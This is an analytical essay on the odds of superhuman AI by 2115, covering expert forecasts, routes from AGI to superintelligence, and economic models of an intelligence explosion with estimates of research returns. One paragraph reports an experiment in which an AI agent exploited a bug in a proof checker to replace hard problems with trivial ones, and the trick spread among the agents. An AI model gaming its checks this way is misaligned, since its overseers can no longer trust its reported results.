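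In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The LEAP figures imply only about 30% by 2045. Alexander mainly argues that AI is already clever enough in some ways for most such work, and that its remaining weaknesses, such as losing track of long tasks, are shrinking at a steady exponential rate. His estimates assume no nuclear war or international pause in AI research, so they are not directly comparable with the panel's unconditional 80%.

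Alexander does not give a figure for 2115, but on the same assumptions it must be at least 75%. The forecasters who use detailed evidence disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, but all think it likely by 2115. Only Davidson's prior is far lower, and it leaves out most of what those forecasters know.

### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

These forecasts are about AI at or somewhat above the level of a good professional, and reaching superintelligence takes further progress. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes four possible routes. Only one of them could produce an intelligence explosion, which is how people commonly imagine that progress.

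The report defines superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so at least ten times faster. It defines AGI as AI that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks, so the gap between the two is larger than in most other forecasts.

One route to superhuman AI is to keep increasing model size, data and computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute", the amount of useful work the hardware can do. Even if spending stopped growing, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost slightly under $1,000 in ten years. Laboratories could then run millions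 of human-level AIs at many times human speed. Growth may not continue long enough, however, because chips and energy are expensive and the supply of high-quality human text may run out this decade.

A century-long deadline makes this route much less dependent on rapid growth. If effective compute grew by only 10% a year, it would still be almost 5,000 times larger in 2115 than it is today. At the report's current rate, that increase would take less than four years.

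AI could also become superhuman collectively. A research institute can solve problems that no single member could, and a large group of AGIs might do the same without any of them being a genius. AIs exchange information far faster than people do, so an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But human groups benefit from having members with different skills, and nobody yet knows how well thousands of copies of one model can replace that variety.

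Superhuman AI could also come from a new paradigm, such as a design that learns from far less data. This route is the hardest to forecast, because anyone who could describe the breakthrough would already have made much of it. Human researchers working at their usual pace could find it, and they have nearly ninety years to do so.

The remaining route is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one, as Good described. According to the report, this could lead to an explosion, soon taper off, or settle anywhere in between. Ruling out an explosion therefore rules out only the fast version of this route. Scaling, organizations and new paradigms remain available, and progress on any of them helps the others.

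A route to superintelligence that needs no intelligence explosion may still take until after 2115. We can use the panel's figures to estimate how much this matters. If superintelligence comes a fixed number of years after AGI, it will exist by 2115 only if AGI arrives at least that many years before then.

| Years from AGI to superintelligence | Latest date for AGI | Chance implied by the panel's figures |
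|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2115 | about 85% |
| 15 | 2100 | 80% |
| 50 | 2065 | 60% |
| 65 | 2050 | 40% |
| 76 | 2039 | 20% |

Even a fifty-year takeoff, which is very slow by the standards of the debate, leaves superintelligence more likely than not by 2115. Alexander's median for a very demanding kind of superintelligence is only ten years after AGI. The table assumes that superintelligence always follows AGI eventually, so every figure should be somewhat lower to allow for a permanent obstacle. But recent progress suggests moving the panel's dates earlier, which would raise the figures in the lower rows most.

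### Why superhuman AI might not arrive by 2115

The 80% from LEAP should already include the chance of bans and disasters, because LEAP did not ask experts to set them aside. A forecaster needs to subtract that chance when starting from Alexander's dates, but not when starting from the LEAP figure.

A lasting halt by law or agreement is perhaps the most plausible obstacle. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop, and thinks a good one could delay such AI by 20 to 50 years. Genewein and colleagues note that large accidents could make further scaling politically impossible, but that economic and military rivalry encourages it and that the world has seldom regulated anything centrally.

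A halt to AI research would be much easier to start than to sustain until 2115. A fifty-year pause that began in 2030 would end in 2080 and leave 35 years for research. A ban would also get harder to enforce as algorithms improve, because small groups could do more with less hardware. For this reason, Alexander is less optimistic about a complete stop than about a slowdown. If a ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting eighty years would be 0.98^80, or about one in five. Multiplying that by Alexander's 40% gives a roughly 8% chance that a halt prevents superhuman AI by 2115. The 2% is invented to illustrate how stable an agreement would have to be.

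A catastrophe could stop research without anyone deciding to stop it. Nielsen thought it hard to argue that the chance of civilization suffering a major regression within a century is below a few percent, given that most past civilizations lasted no more than a few hundred years. Alexander offers what the essay calls "fake numbers" for a thirty-year pause: a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons, and 5% through some form of social decline. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe would reach almost 40% over the 89 years to 2115. However, a catastrophe prevents superhuman AI only if it comes first. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2040, the same rate leaves about a 7% chance of disaster before then. Catastrophe is therefore a serious reason to doubt that superhuman AI will arrive by 2115 mainly if AI would be slow to arrive anyway, or if a long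 ban has delayed it. A disaster caused by superhuman AI would not count, since the AI would already exist.

AI may also face a technical ceiling. One candidate in the DeepMind report is the "abstraction barrier", an idea from co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained on the same amount of text, all written before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If AI can only recombine human concepts, individual systems might never go far beyond human understanding, although they would be faster and remember more. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle whether AI can go beyond recombining human concepts, since proving an old conjecture may take remarkable skill but no new kind of concept.

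Evaluation may be another obstacle. Developers improve AI by scoring its work, which becomes difficult once no human can tell good work from bad. The report describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Training that rewards such tricks would make AI better at cheating instead of mathematics.

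Both problems could slow progress badly, but to prevent superhuman AI until 2115, they would have to block every route to it despite 89 years of research. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs count as well as single systems. A ceiling is more likely to keep AI from reaching the higher thresholds, since AI could pass the lowest one and then stop well short of Bostrom's superintelligence.

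Finally, the whole picture could be wrong in a way nobody has thought of. Alexander gives this as the main reason for dates after 2045, a "residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". There is no specific mechanism to examine, but the possibility limits how confident anyone can be. Suppose a forecaster's reasoning implies a 99.5% chance of superhuman AI by 2115, and the forecaster would say 50% if that reasoning turned out to be worthless. The forecaster can then give 99% overall only if they put the chance that the reasoning is worthless at about 1% or less.

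The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. A person may be sure that superhuman AI will not arrive this century but admit a 1% chance of having misunderstood the subject. If they would put the probability at 50% in that case, their overall estimate should be at least 0.5%, which is 5,000 times one in a million.

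## Modelling how hard self-improvement gets

Most routes to superhuman AI by 2115 need only steady progress, but an intelligence explosion requires AI to get better at improving AI faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. In 1965, Good assumed this would happen. Work by economists has since let researchers express the condition as a single number, r, and try to measure it.

### Good's argument step by step

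Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* takes only a few lines, but it relies on at least four premises:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better one than people can. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design one better than itself.
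3. Each successor can do the same, and the gains stay large enough to add up to a great deal.
4. Nothing stops the machines from using this ability.

Forecasts of superhuman AI already deal with premise 1, and premise 2 is close to true by definition. Premise 4 fails if a war or a ban intervenes, or if the machines are not motivated to build successors. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which requires each gain in ability to produce a large enough further gain. Good's famous passage offers little support for this beyond the word "unquestionably".

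In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent person from superintelligence, which is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. To get from the first to the second, Good's argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If that took a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, the thesis would have to hold for 49 generations.

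Chalmers describes several ways in which the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, which Chalmers considers perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%. Each machine would be better than the one that designed it, but even an endless series of these gains would total only about 21%.

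In reply, Chalmers argues that small differences in design ability have large effects. Alan Turing was not enormously better at designing things than an average person, yet he designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows how much talent matters at a given moment, but it mostly fails to address the worry about diminishing returns, because the next invention may be harder than the last. Chalmers's other, better reply is that a modest increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. He later expressed mild disappointment that no commentator in a journal symposium on the paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

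The thesis is also hard to test because it needs a scale for intelligence, and there is no agreed scale. Suppose four successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800, doubling each time. The base-10 logarithms of those scores are 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, so on a logarithmic scale the gains shrink from 15% to 13% to 12%. Chalmers accepts this point and restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitions about intelligence.

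The thesis also doesn't specify how fast AI would improve. Chalmers allows decades for the step from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence, so the thesis could be true without an intelligence explosion. We need a model that includes time to forecast when superintelligence would arrive.

### Solomonoff's 1985 model

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already built one. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, avoided the problem of measuring intelligence by counting researchers and the cost of computing. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including machines that do the work of computer scientists, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. The model has two equations:

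dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = k c

In the first, the community grows faster when people spend more on machines or get more for their money. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff chose k so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the trend at the time. A community twice as large would halve it every two years.

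In these equations, cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still, until the community becomes infinitely large at a definite date. If R = 1, meaning that one year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, Solomonoff found that this happens after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the result by only about 17 years.

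Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally ("infinity is a bit high") and expected a community at least a hundred times larger after the 11 years. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped applying. He considered the continued fall in the cost of computing the doubtful part, since it had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

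Another problem with Solomonoff's model is that it assumes a given amount of research always cuts the cost of computing by the same percentage, however many improvements people and machines have already found. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. A model that leaves out this growing difficulty will always predict an explosion.

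### The growth equation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example of how the pace of progress changes when research gets harder. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first doubling still takes 2 months, but the second takes 1.5, and efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months.

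Research gets harder in both cases. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, because the workforce doubles each time.

The standard model generalizes this example. It comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. Philosophers usually discuss an explosion in general intelligence, as *Against the singularity hypothesis* does, but in this model A stands for the efficiency of AI software, or how much research a given amount of computing hardware can do. L is the amount of research labor and δ is a constant. Efficiency grows at the rate:

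dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work. If λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is clearer after we divide both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

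(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ / A^β

Once efficiency has doubled, the same researchers achieve half their earlier percentage growth if β = 1, and 71% of it if β = 0.5. Solomonoff in effect set β to 0 and λ to 1.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Once AI does the research, however, L grows along with A. If C is the amount of compute, then L = CA, because hardware that runs software twice as efficient can do twice as much research. Substituting this into the equation gives:

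dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ−β). When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the same rule and add a term for the computing power that experiments need.

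The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the ratio of the two exponents. If the number of researchers in a field doubles at regular intervals, the total research ever done also doubles over each interval, and efficiency doubles r times. An r of 1.4 therefore means that each doubling of cumulative research brings 1.4 doublings of efficiency. In Forethought's example, where no effort is wasted, r is about 0.63 in the case where progress slows and 1.7 in the case where it speeds up.

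If r is below 1, difficulty grows faster than the workforce can make up for, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Efficiency can still pass any level given enough time. If r is exactly 1, the growth in the workforce offsets the growth in difficulty, and every doubling takes the same time.

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor. The times then add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2, so efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date. As with Solomonoff's model, the equation must stop applying before that date. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real infinity.

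Notation varies between papers, and some authors use r for something else. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write φ instead of 1 − β, so their condition for an explosion is φ + λ > 1 when AI labor can readily replace compute in research. In the simple model, all these conditions are equivalent, and both versions of r equal 1 at the borderline but can differ elsewhere. For example, with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4 by the definition used here and 1.2 by Ord's.

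### How long ten doublings take

The table shows how much r affects the time needed for ten doublings of efficiency, which is about a thousandfold gain. In this example, λ is 0.7, compute is fixed, AI does all the research and the first doubling takes one year.

| β | r = λ/β | Exponent on A | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
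| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 years |
| 2.33 | 0.3 | −0.63 | 3.1 times | about 39,000 years |

With r = 1.4, the tenth doubling takes about three and a half months, and the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years. With r = 0.7, the tenth doubling takes six and a half years. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but it hardly matters for a deadline in 2115. Even if AI took over the research only in 2080, a thousandfold gain at r = 0.7 would be complete by about 2110.

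If AI took over the research in 2027, r could be as low as about 0.57 and ten doublings would still fit into the 88 years to 2115. With r between 0.57 and 1, progress would not accelerate, but the thousandfold gain would still arrive by 2115. Showing that r is 0.8 would therefore be a good argument against runaway growth, but it would give almost no reason to doubt large gains this century.

Assuming that the first doubling takes one year keeps the arithmetic easy, but that pace is slow. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months, with people doing nearly all the research. The starting pace matters because r describes only whether progress gets faster or slower from then on. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings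 produce roughly a thirtyfold gain in ten months. At one doubling every six months, the same gain would take two and a half years.

Forethought calls this a fizzle because progress is slowing down. But if an intelligence explosion means years of progress in months, this arguably counts as a small one. Conversely, an r slightly above 1 with a slow start could mean decades of barely noticeable acceleration. A forecaster therefore needs both r and the speed of the first doubling to say whether there will be an explosion.

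The value of λ has a smaller effect. Forethought ignored duplicated effort in its example, which amounts to setting λ to 1, so each doubling at r = 0.7 took 35% longer than the last. With λ = 0.7, each takes 23% longer. More duplication makes successive doublings closer in length, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

### When difficulty threatens superhuman AI as well

In the bottom row of the table, by contrast, where r = 0.3, the first four doublings take about 1, 3, 10 and 30 years and the fifth would take another 93, so only four would be complete after 88 years. Efficiency would have risen about 25-fold by 2115, and nearly all of the next century's research would go into finishing one more doubling.

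Whether a low r prevents superhuman AI depends on how much AI must still improve to reach the chosen threshold when it takes over the research. Even at r = 0.3, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take about 20 years, but software improvements alone would not produce a thousandfold gain in any period worth forecasting. A low r is therefore a much greater obstacle to superintelligence than to general superhuman capability, which AI that can replace AI researchers may already have reached, or nearly reached.

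A faster start does not help much, because each doubling takes three times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, efficiency would rise about 110-fold by 2115 instead of 25-fold, a gain of only about two doublings.

Severe difficulty would also slow human researchers, who have to find the same improvements. When people do the research in the same model, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as the number of researchers. If that number grew by 5% a year, efficiency would double about every 20 years at r = 0.7 and every 46 years at r = 0.3. A forecaster who believes r is this low should therefore lower the estimate for ordinary progress as well as the estimate for an explosion.

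### Compute and human researchers

Holding compute fixed isolates the effect of software, but few people expect compute to stay fixed for long. If it keeps growing, it adds researchers even if software doesn't improve. For r below 1, the doublings then settle at a constant length instead of continuing to get longer, and efficiency grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as compute. At r = 0.7, compute growth of 10% a year would eventually sustain efficiency growth of about 25% a year.

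This greatly changes the most pessimistic case. At r = 0.3, with compute growing by 10% a year, efficiency would rise about 300-fold in 88 years instead of 25-fold. Hardware would also grow about 4,400-fold, so total AI research labor would be over a million times larger than at the start. Superhuman AI would stay out of reach until 2115 only if ideas got harder to find very quickly and compute nearly stopped growing.

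AI may also speed up the growth of compute. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that AI that designs better chips, or automates the whole supply chain including the factories, could produce an explosion even if better software alone never did. These feedback loops might start more gradually than the software one. So if r for software stays below 1, a software intelligence explosion is ruled out, but the other kinds remain possible.

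The equation L = CA also leaves out human researchers, so Whitfill and Wu add human labor to AI labor. This speeds up progress at first but weakens the feedback, because doubling the efficiency of AI no longer doubles total labor. If people do nine-tenths of the research, doubling the efficiency of AI raises total labor by only 10%.

We can work out when the feedback becomes strong enough. Let s be AI's share of all research labor. A 1% rise in efficiency raises total labor by s%, which raises the growth rate by λs%, while the greater difficulty lowers it by β%. With a fixed number of people, progress accelerates only when λs is greater than β, or:

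s > 1/r

With r = 1.4, progress speeds up only once AI supplies more than 71% of the research labor. Suppose AI supplies 10% at the start, λ = 0.7, β = 0.5, and the first doubling takes one year. The doublings then lengthen until the fifth, which takes about 1.8 years, and shorten from the sixth onward. An observer would see several years of slowing progress and might well conclude that an explosion was impossible, even though r was above 1 throughout.

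### More efficient AI and smarter AI

The largest omission is growth in the AI's own intelligence. In the simplest version, doubling A means running twice as many copies of the same AI on the same hardware. Ord remarks that this describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labor explosion, and that the intelligence explosion itself still has to be modeled. A thousandfold gain would turn a thousand competent researchers into a million, which might or might not be enough to produce superintelligence.

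One way to deal with this is to express a gain in intelligence as an equivalent increase in the number of copies. Davidson and Houlden say that software has "doubled" if an improvement speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. A then includes improvements that make AI smarter as well as those that let it run on less compute. This keeps the equation simple, but it requires estimating how many copies a given increase in ability is worth, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their assumptions about this are speculative.

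Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that a weaker AI may be unable to replace a stronger AI or a very good person, however many copies of it are run. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, but this would have to be true if research labor simply added up.

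Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of tasks it can perform. The tasks complement each other, so progress on some cannot fully make up for a lack of progress on the rest.

Suppose that people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and that research needs every task in fixed proportions. All the human researchers can move to that tenth, so research can go at most ten times as fast as it did without AI, even with unlimited AI labor. Tadepalli assumes a degree of substitution between tasks that raises the limit to roughly 370 times. In either case, AI can raise the limit only by becoming able to do more of the tasks, not by becoming more efficient.

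Greater capability alone is also not enough. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same hardware is spread across more tasks and each gets less computing power. An explosion in this model requires improvements in both capability and efficiency to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Each has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines the outcome. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

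This condition is harder to meet than r > 1 in the simple model, and I think it is more realistic, because current AI is very good at some parts of research and poor at others.

Chalmers points out that an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, may not improve other abilities, such as solving social problems. AI that improved explosively at AI research could therefore still fall short of Bostrom's standard for superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains.

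Finally, the equation treats r as a constant, and its simple form exaggerates how sharp the borderline is. In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on raising A to a fixed power. If dA/dt were proportional to A × log(A) instead, growth would be faster than any exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time. Growth could follow this pattern if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew.

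In practice, r will also change as AI improves, and it must eventually fall if software has a ceiling. Each round of improvement takes time and experiments use up computing power, which could slow progress further. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. So a measured r of 1.4 is fairly good evidence about the next few doublings but much weaker evidence about the thirtieth.

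## Measuring the returns to AI research

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they estimate it from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period. Published central estimates for software run from about 0.8 to 1.9, too wide a range to show whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI did the research.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

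The method follows from the growth equation. Suppose research input grows at a steady rate g_R and software efficiency at a steady rate g_A. The extra research pushes the growth of efficiency up in proportion to λ × g_R, while the rising difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down in proportion to β × g_A. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if the two cancel out, which means that β × g_A = λ × g_R. Rearranging gives:

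r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year and research input at 0.86. This means efficiency multiplies by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year, and research input by about 2.4. The estimated return to research is the ratio of the two rates, 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to maintain the pace of progress.

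The 0.86 comes from headcount growth. OpenAI's headcount has grown at a rate of about 0.85 since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and headcount across AI laboratories at about 0.88. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements that differ widely. The last column of the table shows what r would be using each measurement alone.

| What the measurement tracks | Growth per year | Weight | r from this measurement alone |
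|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after subtracting cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute for training language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute for training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains in language models that do not depend on the model's scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

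The price measurement gets half the weight because it concerns inference (running a model after training), and inference efficiency determines how many artificial researchers a laboratory can run on its hardware. But the measurement covers only a few open models over about a year and a half, so Tadepalli adds three longer records of training efficiency. The choice of weights greatly affects r. Without the lowest figure, the same weighting would give an r of about 1.26.

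### The published estimates

Forethought's 2025 paper on software intelligence explosions, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares how fast efficiency doubled in several areas of software with how fast research input grew. Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision, which is research on getting computers to interpret images.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that volunteers have improved for years. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish needed less and less computing to play at a given strength, with a sudden jump in efficiency in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho think that simply dividing growth rates gives only rough estimates, so they also develop statistical models that allow for steady drift, random noise and occasional jumps.

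In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published research papers as a stand-in for research effort.

| Source | Data | Method | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | Efficiency doublings compared with input growth | none given | 1 to 4 |
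| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Range of values for a simulation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Statistical model of Stockfish's progress | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Paper counts, Bayesian estimate | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Paper counts, Bayesian estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly inference prices of language models | Efficiency growth divided by staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

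The ranges are not strictly comparable. Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals, while Tadepalli gives a 95% interval from a simulation. Tadepalli also calculated the chess range, using the standard error of 0.15 that Erdil and colleagues report.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as research input. Tadepalli measures it by staff at the leading laboratories, but research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.21. Dividing the efficiency figure of 0.92 by that rate gives an r of 4.4. If the input also includes the compute that laboratories use for experiments, it grows at 1.15 and r drops to 0.80. All three calculations use the same efficiency figure.

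There is a case for counting only a laboratory's own research inputs, since its staff and computers do most of the work on its models. But laboratories also borrow ideas from outside. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which uses residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision. Counting only language papers would miss that contribution, while counting every vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work. Ho and Whitfill suspect that leaving out academic research biases r downward, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies.

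Their results depend heavily on this choice. The paper counts give 1.89 for language models, with the whole interval above 1. Their second method uses OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Efficiency grows at 1.1 and the combined input at about 1.15, which gives a ratio of about 0.96. So a forecaster who cites the 1.89 as evidence for an explosion is relying heavily on paper counts.

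Economists have had this trouble with other technologies. Erdil and colleagues recount that Nicholas Bloom and co-authors wanted to include the price of light in a 2020 study of research productivity. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, but the economists dropped the case because they couldn't find a way to add up the research behind them. Erdil and colleagues also recommend checking whether a measure of research effort explains the history of progress better than assuming that effort has no effect. Often no available measure passes this basic check. Research effort surely matters, but the records are too short and noisy for economists to tell how much.

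Efficiency is uncertain too. In the computer vision study that Tadepalli uses, the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months, with a 95% interval from four to 25 months. Even if research input had grown at exactly 0.86, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.4 within that interval. The central estimates of r are all fairly close to 1, so errors of this size can easily make a range include values both above and below 1.

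Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives r only if both rates have been steady for long enough, and laboratory staff numbers have boomed since 2022. In an invented field where the true r is 1.4 (λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5), research input grows at 0.2 a year for a long time and efficiency at 0.28. Then the growth of input jumps to 0.86. Efficiency growth takes years to catch up, and after three years it has reached only 0.78. An economist who divided the current growth rates would get 0.91 and conclude that progress could not accelerate. Tadepalli acknowledges that the growth rates come from different periods, and this example suggests that comparing a decade of efficiency data with a recent hiring boom may make r look too low.

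### Tadepalli's two conditions

Even a reliable r of 1.07 would not be enough for an explosion in Tadepalli's model, because r measures only the returns to efficiency. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, also has to improve fast enough.

Let L be the number of human researchers and X the work that AI can do, measured in equivalent researchers. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do. The parameter σ (sigma) measures how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another, and is zero if it cannot do so at all. The total amount of research can never exceed either of these limits:

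L + X

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and AI that can do half of the tasks, the second limit holds its output to that of about 5,900 researchers, however cheap the AI becomes. If the AI learns to do 90% of the tasks, that limit rises to about 370,000. But if the hardware can do the work of only 10,000 researchers, the first limit holds the total to 11,000. Making AI cheaper therefore can't replace making it able to do more tasks, or the reverse.

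Tadepalli calculates an r for each limit by dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of research input, and both values of r have to be above 1. Tadepalli counts doing a familiar task better as efficiency. Capability rises only when AI can do a task it could not do at all before.

### From time horizons to an automated share

Nobody outside the laboratories has a list of all AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli instead infers the growth of AI capability from METR's time-horizon measurements.

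An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays people with relevant experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though it may need only minutes for each, and it will still fail at some short ones. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

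To turn a horizon into an automated share, Tadepalli makes four assumptions:

- The time a person needs is a good measure of how hard a task is for AI.
- AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
- Each task counts in proportion to the working hours it takes.
- The share of hours in tasks longer than a given length follows a power law, so it falls by the same proportion each time that length doubles.

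Under the last assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, which makes the calculation simple. METR's data suggest a fraction of about 60%. If people still had to do 50% of the work, one doubling would reduce that to 20%, the next to 8% and the one after to 3%.

Some of the growth in horizons comes from larger training runs, which are excluded by definition from a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. The human share of research then shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year, the product of the power law's exponent (1.31), software's share of the growth (0.46) and the horizon's growth rate (1.93). Dividing this rate by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives capability returns of about 3.45, well above the required 1. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5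 and raises the second limit roughly 11-fold.

### What 49% of the draws means

None of the six inputs is known exactly. Tadepalli gives each a range, then draws a random value from every range and calculates the two returns, repeating the draw and calculation 200,000 times. For each input, the last column below shows how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear, on average, if a forecaster learned the true value of that input alone.

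| Input | Central value | Range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research input | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Exponent for task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Share of horizon growth from software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | about 0% |

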